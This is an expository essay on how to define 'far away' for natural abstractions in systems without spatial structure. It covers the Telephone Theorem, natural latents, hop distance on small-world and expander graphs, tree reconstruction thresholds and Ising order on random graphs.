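# Defining "far away" in data, networks and neural networks that have no spatial structure

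## What "far away" does in the theory of natural abstractions

The theory of natural abstractions tries to explain why different people, and perhaps different machines, divide the world into much the same concepts. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), has developed most of it since 2020. A natural abstraction is a summary of a system that we would expect many different learners to arrive at, because it contains the information that matters elsewhere. "Elsewhere" has an obvious meaning in physical systems, but in many other systems someone has to define it.

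In a sealed box of gas, a chunk the size of a sugar cube contains more than 10¹⁹ molecules. Someone who knew the position and velocity of every one could predict the next instant inside the cube. Almost none of that knowledge would help them predict a second cube at the far end of the box, because collisions scramble it on the way. Once the gas has reached equilibrium, an observer can infer only the temperature and pressure of one cube from the other. Physical space defines "far away" in this example, since molecules affect only their neighbors and a ruler shows which chunks are far apart.

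A friendship network is a list of who knows whom, with no built-in measure of distance. Two people in it could count as close because they share a friend, a city or a profession. Distance is even less clear in a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. For each word or word-piece in a text, a transformer holds a vector of numbers, which many successive layers update. The arithmetic doesn't determine whether nearness between two of those numbers should depend on adjacent words, adjacent layers or similar directions in the vector space.

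Distance matters to the theory because it explains why learners with different aims should end up with the same summaries. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, give the example of a mouse fleeing a cat. The effects of each hair's movement are too small and too quickly lost in noise for the mouse to use, but the effects of the cat's position and direction last. An animal watching the cat for other reasons would also find the hairs' movement useless and its position and direction worth tracking.

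An early definition stated this formally. Wentworth (2020), in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, gave each variable Xᵢ a set of variables that count as nearby and asked for a summary f(Xᵢ) that keeps everything relevant to the rest:

P(X_far | Xᵢ) = P(X_far | f(Xᵢ)).

For an astronomer predicting the path of the sun, f reduces another star to its total mass and the location of its center of mass. The definition leaves the choice of the nearby set to the application, which may base it on positions in space, on time or on the structure of a graph.

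### Measuring what gets through

The bit is the unit of uncertainty: the outcome of a fair coin flip is worth one bit. The entropy H(X) is the average uncertainty about X in bits, and mutual information is the part of it that disappears when one learns another variable:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

Wentworth's *Abstractions as Redundant Information* uses a coin and a paper record of it that is wrong 10% of the time. Reading the record reduces an observer's uncertainty about the coin from 1 bit to 0.469 bits on average, so the mutual information between the coin and the record is 0.531 bits.

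Suppose a clerk then copies the record onto a fresh sheet, again with a 10% chance of error, a second clerk copies that sheet in the same way, and so on. The nth sheet matches the coin with probability ½ + ½ × 0.8ⁿ. Every sheet also shows the result of a second, unrelated coin, which the clerks always copy correctly.

| Sheet | Chance that it matches the first coin | Bits about the first coin | Bits about both coins |
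|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.531 | 1.531 |
| 2 | 82% | 0.320 | 1.320 |
| 3 | 75.6% | 0.198 | 1.198 |
| 5 | 66.4% | 0.079 | 1.079 |
| 10 | 55.4% | 0.008 | 1.008 |
| 20 | 50.6% | 0.0001 | 1.0001 |

If you know sheet 5, the coins and sheets 1 to 4 give you no further information about sheet 9. Sheet 5 is a Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables inside it independent of those outside. Most blankets contain many variables. For example, a complete shell of air around a hot toaster is a blanket between the toaster and a thermometer across the kitchen, and a wider shell around the first is another. Blankets nested like this form a Markov chain, a sequence in which each member depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it.

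The data processing inequality applies to every such chain. If Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y). A clerk may rewrite a sheet in code or average several entries, but cannot restore information about the coins that was missing from the previous sheet.

### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth named the Telephone Theorem after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. The theorem concerns a chain M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → …, where each M may be a blanket of variables. Chan, Lang and Jenner supplied the first full formal version. For each Mₙ there is a function fₙ whose value fₙ(Mₙ) retains everything that Mₙ reveals about M₀. As n grows, these values converge in probability to a fixed random variable, meaning that the chance of any noticeable difference from that variable goes to zero. The function fₙ gives the probability distribution over M₀ that an observer would hold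 after seeing Mₙ.

The proof starts from the kind of falling column in the table. By the data processing inequality, I(M₀; M₁) ≥ I(M₀; M₂) ≥ …, and mutual information cannot go below zero. A sequence that only falls and has a floor must converge, so, provided the first term is finite, the drops eventually become as small as one likes. For a Markov chain each drop has a second meaning:

I(M₀; Mₙ) − I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) = I(M₀; Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁).

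The right-hand side is the information Mₙ would add about M₀ for someone who already knows Mₙ₊₁. When it is close to zero, an observer who knows Mₙ₊₁ would barely change any probabilities for M₀ on also learning Mₙ. Information about M₀ can reach Mₙ₊₁ only through Mₙ, so knowing both blankets gives the same probabilities for M₀ as knowing Mₙ alone. Observers at n and n+1 therefore hold nearly the same probabilities for M₀. This means that whatever survives far down the chain is a quantity one can compute, with nearly the same result, from each successive blanket. In the clerks example, the probabilities for the first coin drift from 90/10 towards 50/50, which is no information, while the second coin stays certain, so the limit of fₙ is the second coin.

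Wentworth has summed this up by describing information as either perfectly conserved or completely lost in the long run. Information can be conserved in this sense even if no two blankets match exactly at any finite stage, as one of Wentworth's own examples shows. Someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of a first, each with an independent error of standard deviation σ, and throws the first away. They then do the same with each new piece, and so on. No string has exactly its parent's length. But the average length of the 2ᵏ strings in generation k picks up new error of variance only σ²/2ᵏ, and these variances never add up to more than σ². After any number of generations, the average of the imperfect copies therefore still gives the original length to within about σ.

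The theorem also covers only the limit of infinitely many blankets, and Chan, Lang and Jenner argue that the abstractions people use mostly apply at finite distances. The speed of a spinning gear matters to somebody standing a few feet away, but noise has wiped out that information by the time it reaches another galaxy or a sufficiently remote future. Taken literally, the limit would discard the gear's speed along with the jiggling of its atoms. A finite version would have to look for plateaus, stretches of many blankets over which hardly any bits are lost, and the theorem does not guarantee that any exist before the limit. Wentworth accepted this criticism too, and later said that the finite case had proved harder than expected.

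The theorem also puts no limit on the size of what survives. If every clerk copies an entire encyclopedia without error, all the conditions hold and the surviving summary is the encyclopedia. This matters because the usual appeal of an abstraction is that it is much smaller than what it summarizes. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth called the claim that physical systems have low-dimensional summaries at a distance "basically proven", while noting that the dimension still had to be dealt with. Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that the claim was precisely about dimension. Wentworth agreed that the wording had been too strong, and wrote that the belief that exactly conserved quantities would be few came from experience with physics and may well be false in general. Undated slides by Wentworth instead present as an empirical finding that one can choose the chunks so that their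 summaries have few dimensions. This is plausible for gases and gears, but would need to be measured for a network or a transformer.

### Distance as a choice of blankets

*Abstractions as Redundant Information* defines "far away" by a choice of sequence of blankets rather than by physical distance. Two variables are far apart if many layers of the sequence lie between them. This choice can greatly change what information survives at a distance. For example, consider 100 rows of clerks with no contact between rows, where each row starts from its own coin flip and passes the result eastward without error. The theorem holds whether the blankets are successive columns or successive rows. With columns, all 100 bits survive to any distance, but with rows, nothing survives even the first step because the rows are independent.

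Chan, Lang and Jenner make this point about blankets and extend it to the variables used to build them. In their example, two particles are known to lie on the same side of zero. Suppose both sit near +1 or both near −1, each with its own small jitter. If the system is described by the particles' two positions, the information about the side is redundant, because the side can be determined from either position. Physicists also describe such a pair by its center of mass and the separation between the particles. In those coordinates, the side can be determined only from the center of mass, because the separation is just jitter, so the information is no longer redundant even though the system is the same.

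Wentworth answered that physics gives a strongly preferred way to divide up the world. Influences travel through space from neighbor to neighbor, so it makes no sense to mix the states of distant patches into one variable, while mixing within a patch does no harm. One of the critics replied that a large number of particles can reasonably be described by their center of mass and their displacements from it, which mixes distant patches. Wentworth seems to have the stronger argument for gases, since the locality is a fact about the forces. A friendship network or a body of text lacks this locality, so the critics' objection still applies there. Wentworth's later definition of shared information, which repeatedly resamples variables, aims to remove the dependence on blankets, but it still needs a list of variables to resample.

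### Natural latents

The current form of the theory replaces the chain with a set of chunks, groups of variables that stand for parts of the system far from each other. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, define a natural latent over chunks X₁, …, Xₙ as a variable Λ that meets two conditions. (A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain the data without observing it directly.)

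The first is mediation. Once Λ is known, the chunks are independent of each other:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ).

The second is redundancy. Each chunk alone determines Λ, so H(Λ | Xᵢ) = 0 for every i, or at most a small error ε in the approximate version.

In a gas at equilibrium, temperature meets both conditions for widely separated chunks. (If pressure varies from box to box, Λ has to include it too.) Someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about the molecules of one chunk by examining those of another, and anyone can find the temperature by measuring a single chunk. Redundancy keeps Λ from holding too much. The complete list of molecular positions and velocities in chunk 1 would satisfy mediation, since conditioning on it leaves nothing more to learn about chunk 1, but nobody could work out that list from chunk 2. Mediation keeps Λ from holding too little.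 The answer to "is the gas above 50°C?" satisfies redundancy, except right at the threshold, but it leaves the chunks dependent, because the temperature of one chunk still helps predict the temperature of another.

Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists between two chunks if and only if the chunks are independent given some quantity that can be computed from either chunk with the same result. By the Telephone Theorem, the far end of a chain of blankets produces this condition in the limit. The newer natural latent formulation handles approximation better, and for given chunks the natural latent is unique up to relabeling.

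Chunks must also be big enough to reveal Λ. In the gas, a thimbleful is big enough but a single molecule is not. Similarly, one flip of a coin with unknown bias gives little information about the bias, so three flips have no natural latent. Grouping many flips together helps. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability, flipped 1,000 times and then 1,000 times more. The second batch predicts the median result of the first with only about 0.06 bits of uncertainty left, nearly all of it from coins that are almost fair. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* recommends the same grouping for 1,000 rolls of a loaded die, which become two chunks of 500.

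Wentworth and Lorell's results assume that two agents already share a way of splitting what they observe into chunks. They usually picture the chunks as separated in space or time, but the mathematics does not require this. The definition of a natural latent applies to any partition, however arbitrary, though a given partition may not have one.

### What a constructed distance has to do

For the gas, space supplies both the blankets and the chunks. A distance defined for another kind of system has to reproduce three things that space provides automatically.

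The distance must sort the variables around any starting point into layers, such that influence from the inside to the outside passes through every layer between. A table of pairwise similarity scores does not ensure this. If a variable at distance 2 directly affects one at distance 9, the layers from 3 to 8 are not blankets, and the data processing inequality no longer guarantees that information about the start cannot increase from one layer to the next.

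Information also has to fall substantially along that order. If a rule places perfect copies at greater and greater distances, the summary is as large as the system. Losing all the information is a legitimate result, in which case the natural latent is empty and the chunks have nothing in common. In the useful cases, most of the bits are lost early and a few persist over a long stretch.

The system must also have room for many chunks that are far from each other, each large enough to reveal what they share. A cube of 100 × 100 × 100 sites has space for 125 chunks ten sites wide with gaps of ten between them. Along the clerks' chain, a gap of ten already cuts one bit to 0.008. If every variable is one step from every other, no two chunks are far apart and the whole system is a single chunk. Mediation then holds automatically, and redundancy requires only that Λ be a function of that chunk,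 so every function of the system counts as a natural latent.

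## Distance as hops in a graph, and its failure in small-world and expander graphs

Many systems without a spatial layout still form a graph, a set of nodes with edges joining some of the pairs. The simplest way to define distance in a graph is to count edges. The hop distance between two nodes is the smallest number of edges on any path from one to the other. In a friendship network, your friends are one hop away, and their friends are two hops away unless they are also your friends. If edges run both ways and the graph is connected, hop distance is a metric, because it is symmetric and going through a third node never makes the path shorter.

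Using hop distance in the theory of natural abstractions requires that the nodes be variables and that each edge be a direct dependence between two of them. In such a graphical model, someone who knows a variable's neighbors learns nothing more about it from the rest of the graph. If the edges have a direction, two variables that jointly influence a third also count as neighbors. The variables exactly r hops from a starting node form a Markov blanket between the nearer and farther variables, because every path between the two groups crosses that layer. This is true of any graphical model, but whether information falls off with distance, and whether there is room for many distant chunks, depends on the graph's shape.

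### Hop counts depend on how someone draws the graph

Suppose B is a copy of A that is wrong 10% of the time, and an edge joins the two. If B instead copies a relay C, which copies A, and each link has an error rate of 5.28%, B still differs from A 10% of the time because two errors cancel. The joint distribution of A and B is the same, but they are now two hops apart instead of one. With 99 relays and an error rate of about 0.11% per link, they are 100 hops apart.

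Leaving variables out has the opposite effect. An archivist who kept only every tenth sheet from the line of clerks would draw sheet 10 next to sheet 20. *Conditioning and covariance on caterpillars* (2014), a study of noisy copying down a tree, lists several ways to redraw such a tree without changing the joint distribution of its leaves. One of them converts any tree into one where no node has more than three neighbors. This turns a hub with eight leaves, all two hops from each other, into a tree where some leaves are at least five hops apart.

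A reader of Wentworth's work on the Telephone Theorem raised a related objection. Light from a star ten light-years away seems to reach the eye in one hop, and a century-old photograph of the star adds only one more. Wentworth answered that the light crosses many layers of mostly empty space, where something could block it at any point, and that the photograph has to survive many years, during which it could fade. The journey seems like a single hop because almost nothing is lost at each layer. This answer works for starlight because there are physical layers between the star and the eye. It doesn't help with a friendship network, because the number of physical layers a phone call crosses has nothing to do with how strongly two friends influence each other.

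One repair is to give each edge a length based on how much information is lost along it. For yes/no variables, let λ be 1 minus twice the error rate, which is the correlation between the two ends of the edge. Correlations multiply along a path (0.8 ≈ 0.894 × 0.894), so lengths of −ln λ add, and A and B are 0.223 apart with or without relays. But this requires knowing the correlations first, so the distance is built from correlation and is no longer read off the graph.

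### Wentworth's experiment on a planar mesh

Hop distance can work well if the list of variables is fixed. In *Computing Natural Abstractions* (2021), Wentworth tested this on a random network of 50,000 variables. The graph was a Delaunay triangulation, a mesh of triangles connecting nearby points scattered over a plane. Each variable was a weighted sum of its parents plus independent Gaussian noise, with random weights of variance ⅔. Computing abstractions exactly is intractable for networks in general, but ordinary matrix operations can do it for a linear Gaussian network. Wentworth chose the mesh because most of its nodes are far from each other, as most places in physical space are.

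Wentworth picked two distant neighborhoods of 109 and 129 variables and computed the covariance between every variable in one and every variable in the other. A singular value decomposition splits this covariance matrix into components. Each component pairs a weighted sum of the first neighborhood's variables with a weighted sum of the second's, and its singular value measures how strongly the two sums vary together. The number of nonzero singular values is the number of summary variables needed to capture everything in one neighborhood that is relevant to the other.

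The largest singular values were about 599,000, 122, 0.19 and 0.001, and the rest were smaller. Rounding error makes it hard to tell a tiny value from zero. Wentworth thought that at most 7 were truly nonzero, and probably only about 3, so about 3 numbers could replace the neighborhood's 109 variables.

Wentworth then repeated the calculation between the first neighborhood and a third neighborhood of the mesh. The summary again needed at most 8 variables and probably about 3. The two leading weighted sums were almost the same as those found using the second neighborhood, with correlations of about 0.996. The theory predicts this, since a natural abstraction should not depend on which distant neighborhood one uses to find it.

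To check that the summary was not just the neighborhood's boundary, Wentworth widened the neighborhood hop by hop around a fixed center. The number of boundary variables grew, while the number of summary variables stayed flat. The check was needed because the boundary is a Markov blanket, so it contains all the neighborhood's information about the variables outside it.

The counts are uncertain. The singular values are raw covariances, which do not translate directly into bits. For the third neighborhood, the fourth value was about 2,200, but Wentworth discounted it because it was only about three billionths of the first, close to the limit of numerical precision. Wentworth also set the weights at the boundary between two regimes. With smaller weights, noise wipes out everything over a distance, and with larger ones, a single component dominates the whole network. Wentworth expected a network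 that abstracts well at this boundary to abstract well on either side of it too.

Wentworth expected the method to do worse on Erdős–Rényi graphs, which join each pair of nodes at random with the same small probability. The greatest distance in such a graph grows only logarithmically with the number of nodes, so nodes are almost never far apart. When Wentworth reran the experiment on these graphs, it worked "surprisingly well", considering that the neighborhoods were only a few steps apart. The summaries needed about 10 or 12 variables instead of 2 to 4, which is still a large compression. But the leading components from different vantage points matched only some of the time. This is a bigger problem for the theory than the extra variables, because observers in different parts of the network would arrive at different summaries.

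Wentworth regarded these graphs as a poor model of the physical world, where influences pass through nearby intermediate variables. Most measured networks, even social and gene regulatory networks, have clusters that a purely random graph lacks. But a network can have many clusters and still have very short paths.

### The Lightcone Theorem

Wentworth's later Lightcone Theorem connects hop distance to shared information exactly. It uses a resampler, known in statistics as a Gibbs sampler, which at each step picks some variables, no two of them neighbors, and redraws each at random given the current values of its neighbors. The resampler starts from a state X⁰ drawn from the system's own distribution and runs for T steps to reach a state Xᵀ. Redrawing in this way preserves the distribution, so Xᵀ is as typical a state as X⁰. By the theorem, any sets of variables in Xᵀ that lie at least 2T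 hops apart are exactly independent of each other given X⁰.

The proof uses the fact that influence spreads at most one hop per step. At each step, a variable's new value depends on its neighbors and on one fresh random draw, so after T steps it can depend only on X⁰ and on draws made fewer than T hops away. Two sets that are 2T hops apart share none of these draws. The draws are independent and are the only randomness left once X⁰ is fixed, so the two sets are independent given X⁰.

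X⁰ therefore mediates between distant chunks, as a natural latent must. This alone is a weak result, because X⁰ is as large as the system. The gain has to come from the resampler, which overwrites most of the information in X⁰ and leaves a small part that still affects Xᵀ. T must be large enough for that overwriting to happen, but small enough that the graph still contains chunks 2T apart.

Both are possible on a square grid of 1,000 by 1,000 nodes. Opposite corners are 1,998 hops apart, and the resampler can redraw every variable in two steps by alternating between the black and white squares of a checkerboard. With T = 50 it redraws everything 25 times, and the chunks need to be only 100 hops apart. In a random graph with a million nodes and ten edges at each, no two nodes are more than about ten hops apart, so T can be at most 5. Redrawing every variable once takes at least three steps,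 because the graph contains loops of odd length, so five steps allow only one full pass. At T = 6 the theorem is still true, but it applies to no pair of chunks because no two nodes are 12 hops apart.

*Central limit theorem for high temperature spin models via martingale embedding* (2025) makes the same idea quantitative. If a resampler approaches its long-run behavior exponentially fast, then after a time proportional to the distance between two variables it is almost at equilibrium, yet with overwhelming probability no influence has passed from one variable to the other. Their covariance therefore falls exponentially with hop distance. This bound is useful over 100 hops, but a correlation that is multiplied by 0.6 at each hop is still about 0.05 after six hops, and hundreds of thousands of nodes may be that close.

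### Why decay per hop is not enough

The number of nodes at a given distance matters because many weak clues can add up to a strong one. In the simplest case, a tree, the root holds the result of a fair coin flip and every node has b children. Each child copies its parent's value with probability λ and otherwise gets a fresh coin flip. (The clerks, with their 10% error rate, have λ = 0.8 and b = 1.) The root's value is copied at every hop to a node r hops below with probability λʳ, and otherwise a fresh flip makes that node independent of the root, so their correlation is λʳ. *Polynomial mixing of the critical Ising model on sparse Erdos-Renyi graphs* (2025) gives the same rule for magnetic spins on a tree, where the correlation between two spins is the product of the correlations along the path joining them.

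When the correlation ρ is small, one such node provides about 0.72ρ² bits about the root, which here is 0.72λ²ʳ. That level has bʳ nodes. *Survey*, Mossel's review of information flow on trees, cites a proof that the whole level never provides more information about the root than the sum of what its nodes provide separately. The total is therefore at most about 0.72(bλ²)ʳ bits, which goes to zero as r grows if bλ² is below 1.

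When bλ² is above 1, adding up the values of the whole level is enough to keep some of the information. Write the values as +1 and −1 and let S be their sum. If the root is +1, the average of S is (bλ)ʳ. The average of S² is

bʳ × [1 + (1 − 1/b) × (x + x² + … + xʳ)], where x = bλ².

The terms in x come from pairs of nodes that share an ancestor below the root and therefore share errors. The correlation between S and the root is the average of S divided by the square root of the average of S². For x above 1, the square of the average of S and the average of S² both grow like b²ʳλ²ʳ, so the correlation levels off above zero, while for x below 1 it shrinks toward zero.

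With three children per node, 3λ² is 0.75 for λ = 0.5 and 1.08 for λ = 0.6. The table shows the correlation with the root for one node and for the sum over its level.

| Hops from root | Nodes at that level | One node, λ = 0.5 | Whole level, λ = 0.5 | One node, λ = 0.6 | Whole level, λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.6 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 243 | 0.031 | 0.31 | 0.078 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 0.001 | 0.14 | 0.006 | 0.43 |
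| 20 | 3.5 billion | 0.000001 | 0.03 | 0.00004 | 0.37 |
| 40 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 10⁻¹² | 0.002 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.34 |

In both cases, any single node is almost uncorrelated with the root. For λ = 0.6, the correlation between the root and the sum over a level approaches ⅓ as depth increases. Probabilists call bλ² = 1 the Kesten–Stigum threshold, after the two mathematicians who identified it in 1966 while studying branching populations.

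Wentworth's repeatedly copied string has the same structure with b = 2. A string in generation 20 has accumulated 20 independent errors and is typically off by about 4.5σ, but the average of its generation stays within about σ. If each string had only one successor, the error in the average would also grow without limit.

A square grid has only 4r nodes at distance r. If correlations fall by a constant factor λ < 1 per hop, the squared correlations at that distance sum to 4r × λ²ʳ, which goes to zero as r grows. A grid therefore has too few distant nodes to make up for the decay. A graph in which the number of nodes multiplies with each hop may have enough.

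### What the threshold settles

For two labels and symmetric errors, the exact threshold is bλ² = 1. At or below it, no method can recover anything about the root from a sufficiently distant level, while above it a majority vote over the whole level does better than guessing.

*Robust Reconstruction on Trees with a Growing Alphabet* (Lee, 2026) recounts that, with more labels, the threshold is still exact for an observer who sees only how many nodes have each label. But with five or more labels, an observer who sees which node has which label can sometimes recover information below the threshold. When the number of labels is very large, the condition becomes bλ > 1. Two nodes in different branches are then very unlikely to share a label by chance, so a repeated label reveals a common ancestor.

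The case b = 3, λ = 0.5 falls between the two conditions, since bλ² is 0.75 and bλ is 1.5. With two labels, all information about the root is lost. With a very large number of labels, about a third of such trees have unbroken lines of copies running to any depth in at least two of the root's three branches, and in those trees an observer can identify the root's label with near certainty. Information can survive even with zero correlation, and *The Kesten-Stigum Reconstruction Bound Is Tight for Roughly Symmetric Binary Channels* mentions a copying rule with λ = 0 for which the root is still recoverable.

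The survival of information about the root is also not enough to make the root a natural latent. If the three branches below the root are the chunks, the root's value mediates between them exactly. But with λ = 0.6, even an observer who knew the top node of a branch would guess the root correctly only 80% of the time. No branch alone determines the root, so the redundancy condition fails by a wide margin at any depth.

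The threshold applies to trees, where each node receives a bit from one parent. Makur, Mossel and Polyanskiy (2020), in *Broadcasting on Two-Dimensional Regular Grids*, studied a bit that spreads through a triangular grid whose kth layer has k + 1 nodes. Most nodes receive two noisy bits from the layer above and combine them with a fixed logical rule. They proved that the original bit is lost at any noise level if all these nodes use AND or all use XOR, and they conjectured the same for every rule.

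In earlier work, they replaced the grid with random wiring, in which each node takes a majority vote of three or more inputs. If the noise is low enough, the bit survives even when layer k has only a fixed multiple of log k nodes. At layer 1,000 the grid has 1,001 nodes, while the randomly wired network needs only a fixed multiple of 7. So in graphs with loops, the number of nodes at each distance doesn't determine whether the bit survives. Neighboring nodes in a grid share most of their ancestors, so they tend to be wrong together. Random wiring makes the errors in a node's inputs more independent, so a majority vote can correct them.

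### Small worlds and expanders

Graphs of the same size can have very different typical hop distances. In the grid of 1,000 by 1,000 nodes, the average distance between two nodes is about 667 hops. In a random graph with a million nodes and ten edges at each, it is about ln(1,000,000)/ln 9, or roughly 6. Six hops from a node in the middle of the grid reach 85 nodes, counting the starting node, while six hops in the random graph reach about half of the million nodes.

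Few networks that people study are completely random, and Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz proposed a family of graphs between regular lattices and random graphs. Barrat and Weigt, in *On the properties of small-world network models*, analyze the construction, which starts with N nodes on a ring, each joined to its 2k nearest neighbors. With probability p, one end of each link is then moved to a node chosen at random. At p = 0 the average distance is about N/4k, which is 50,000 hops for a million nodes with ten neighbors each. At p = 1 it is about ln N/ln(2k − 1), which is 6 hops for the same size and number of neighbors.

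Barrat and Weigt found that the change from one kind of graph to the other has no threshold in p. For any p above zero, the graph becomes a small-world graph, with distances that grow only like the logarithm of N, once the ring has many more than about 1/p nodes. In simulations, a fixed number of rewired links halved the average distance regardless of the ring's size. Rewiring so few links hardly changes the local structure. The share of pairs of a node's neighbors that are linked to each other is multiplied by about (1 − p)³, a drop of about 3% at p = 0.01.

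This makes hop distance sensitive to small errors in the data. On a ring with five million links, a few dozen wrongly recorded links could make the distance between typical nodes several times shorter while leaving nearly every neighborhood unchanged. Distances that take account of all paths between two nodes, such as diffusion and resistance distance, depend less on any single link.

An expander is a graph with no bottlenecks. *The weak limit of Ising models on locally tree-like graphs* (Montanari, Mossel and Sly, 2009) uses a standard definition: for some constant c > 0, every set S containing at most a given fraction of the nodes, here half, has at least c|S| edges leaving it. Random graphs in which every node has the same number of edges, three or more, are almost always expanders. A finite tree is not an expander, because parts of it near the leaves have too few neighbors outside, as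 *Expansion creates spin-glass order in finite-connectivity models* (Placke, Sommers and colleagues, 2025) points out. Removing a single edge can cut off a whole branch. A small-world ring with few shortcuts is not an expander either. In a ring of a million nodes with ten neighbors each and 1% of links rewired, I expect about 40 stretches of 100 consecutive nodes that no shortcut touches.

Expansion makes it hard to find chunks that have small boundaries and are far apart. In the square grid, a block of 100 by 100 nodes contains 10,000 nodes and has only 400 edges leaving it. A connected region of the same size in the random graph with ten edges per node typically has about 80,000 edges leaving it, and the blanket around it contains far more variables than the region itself. Chunks in this random graph also overlap at small radii: all nodes within three hops of a given node form a chunk of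 911 nodes, and two such chunks around randomly chosen centers share almost one node on average.

### Aligned spins on random graphs

Short distances between nodes would matter less if correlations died out even over those distances. The Ising model, a textbook model of a magnet, shows when correlations persist. Every node has a spin of +1 or −1, and a pattern of spins is more probable the more neighboring pairs agree. A parameter β sets the strength of this preference, and on a tree the correlation across one edge is λ = tanh β. A system has long-range order if spins remain correlated however far apart they are.

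Every node has four neighbors in both a square grid and a random 4-regular graph, but spins become ordered on the grid only when the strength λ exceeds 0.414, compared with ⅓ on the random graph. At λ = 0.4, distant spins on the grid are therefore nearly independent, while most spins on the random graph align. Solving the equation for the strength of this alignment in *Characterizing the limiting critical Potts measures on locally regular-tree-like expander graphs* (2025) gives an average spin of about +0.81 or −0.81, so two distant spins agree about 83% of the time.

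Longer paths account for this, since a correlation of 0.4 per hop along the shortest path is nearly gone after ten hops. From any node of the random graph, each path can continue in b = 3 ways without doubling back, so there are about 3ʳ paths of length r, or about 3ʳ/n to any particular one of the n nodes. If each contributes about λʳ, the total is (3λ)ʳ/n, which grows with r whenever 3λ is above 1. This rough count gives the correct threshold of ⅓. Hop distance misleads here because the many long paths matter more than the one short path that defines the distance.

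The Kesten–Stigum count for λ = 0.4 is 3 × 0.16 = 0.48, so on a tree a typical distant level gives no information about the root. But if every spin of a distant level were set to +1, the root would be +1 about 85% of the time, however far away the level was. *Reconstruction of symmetric Potts Models* (2008) separates the question of whether some arrangement of the leaves is informative about the root from the question of whether a typical one is. A random graph has no outer level to set, but the distant surroundings of each node are other nodes of the same graph, and once most of those align they have much the same effect as a level fixed at +1.

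Montanari and colleagues proved this for graphs in which every node has k edges and nearly every neighborhood looks like a tree. When (k − 1) tanh β is above 1, the spins around a typical node behave like an equal mixture of a mostly-plus state and a mostly-minus state. Basak and Dembo (2012), in *Ferromagnetic Ising Measures on Large Locally Tree-Like Graphs*, extended the result to Erdős–Rényi graphs and other random graphs whose nodes have different numbers of edges.

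If the graph is also an expander, the overall majority is close to a natural latent. Montanari and colleagues showed that, among states with a plus majority, averages over the whole graph hardly fluctuate, so distant spins are nearly uncorrelated on average given the majority. Any reasonably large sample of nodes also reveals the majority. A single bit therefore summarizes what distant parts of a million-node graph have in common, even though typical nodes are only about a dozen hops apart.

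Without expansion, a graph can lack a single shared summary. Montanari and colleagues consider several separate copies of the same graph, or copies joined in a ring by a few edges. Each copy can then have its own majority, so the whole system needs one bit per copy, and no copy reveals the majority of the others. The lack of bottlenecks in an expander therefore makes hop distance fail but also gives the whole graph one shared summary.

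Shortcuts strengthen order even in a graph that starts as a grid. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Third-order transitions in Ising and Potts models on Watts-Strogatz small-world networks*, simulated spins on square grids of up to 480 by 480 nodes after rewiring some or all of the links. The temperature below which the spins align was about 2.24 with 10% of links rewired, 2.76 with 30% and 3.24 with all of them. They sampled temperatures in steps of about 0.1, so the 10% figure is indistinguishable from the exact value of 2.27 for an unaltered grid, but the later rise is much larger than a step.

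### When correlations do decay on expanders

Expansion alone does not create long-range order. Below the threshold, correlations on random graphs die out within a few hops, so distant parts are uncorrelated. Work from 2025 and 2026 has identified more cases where this happens.

One example is the problem of pairing up nodes along edges so that the total weight of the chosen edges is as large as possible. The best pairing depends on the whole graph, but *Correlation Decay for Maximum Weight Matchings on Sparse Graphs* (2025) proves that when weights are drawn at random from an exponential distribution, a weight's influence on which edges are chosen dies out with distance in some sparse graphs. This holds for graphs that look locally like trees and have a bounded number of edges per node (including random regular graphs), and for all graphs with at most three edges per node.

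Another is the hard-core model, a random choice of nodes in which no two neighbors may both be chosen. On a tree, a strong enough preference for choosing many nodes lets a distant level fix the pattern at the root, because the choices alternate between even and odd levels. A random graph has loops of odd length, which disrupt this alternation. *A simple proof of rapid mixing on random regular graphs beyond uniqueness* (Göbel, Jenssen and colleagues, 2026) reproves a recent result by Chen and others that a resampler still reaches equilibrium quickly on random regular graphs at strengths somewhat beyond the point where distant levels start to affect the root of the tree. For Ising spins, which prefer to agree, order on the random graph begins exactly at the corresponding point. Distant information can therefore persist or disappear on the same graph, with the same hop distances, depending on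 the kind of interaction.

The random-cluster model keeps or removes each edge of a graph at random, with a bias that depends on a parameter q. *Near linear mixing of random-cluster Glauber dynamics on random regular graphs* (2026) completes the account of how quickly resampling the edges brings the model to equilibrium when q is above 2. Equilibration is fast when edges are rare or common, but slow in a range between, where the system can remain in its starting state for a very long time.

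Ising spins with interactions above the threshold also settle quickly if their starting state favors one majority. *Rapid mixing within a phase for Ising models* (2026) shows this on random graphs with d edges per node for interaction strengths down to about 1/d, close to the point where order first appears. Earlier proofs needed interactions stronger by a factor of about log d. Resampling quickly erases every detail of the starting state except the majority, as it must if the majority is the one summary that all the spins share.

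Other interactions on expanders can leave far more than one bit. Placke and colleagues studied spins that interact in groups of more than two, with rules equivalent to those of an error-correcting code. They proved that at low temperature, for large enough groups on random regular graphs, the possible states split into separate clusters whose number grows exponentially with the number of spins n. The system stays in one cluster for a very long time, and each cluster has an exponentially small share of the total probability. Specifying the cluster therefore takes a number of bits proportional to n, which is more than a small chunk of the graph can hold.

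## Renormalizing networks: path length, diffusion and hidden coordinates

Physicists use renormalization to find out which details of a spatial system matter at large distances. They coarse-grain the system repeatedly and track how its rules change with scale. Since about 2000 they have tried to extend the method to networks. *Network Renormalization* (Gabrielli, Garlaschelli and colleagues, 2024) divides it into three steps. The first defines blocks of nearby parts, and the second averages out the detail inside each block. The third updates the couplings, the numbers that set how strongly parts influence each other, so that they describe the influence between blocks.

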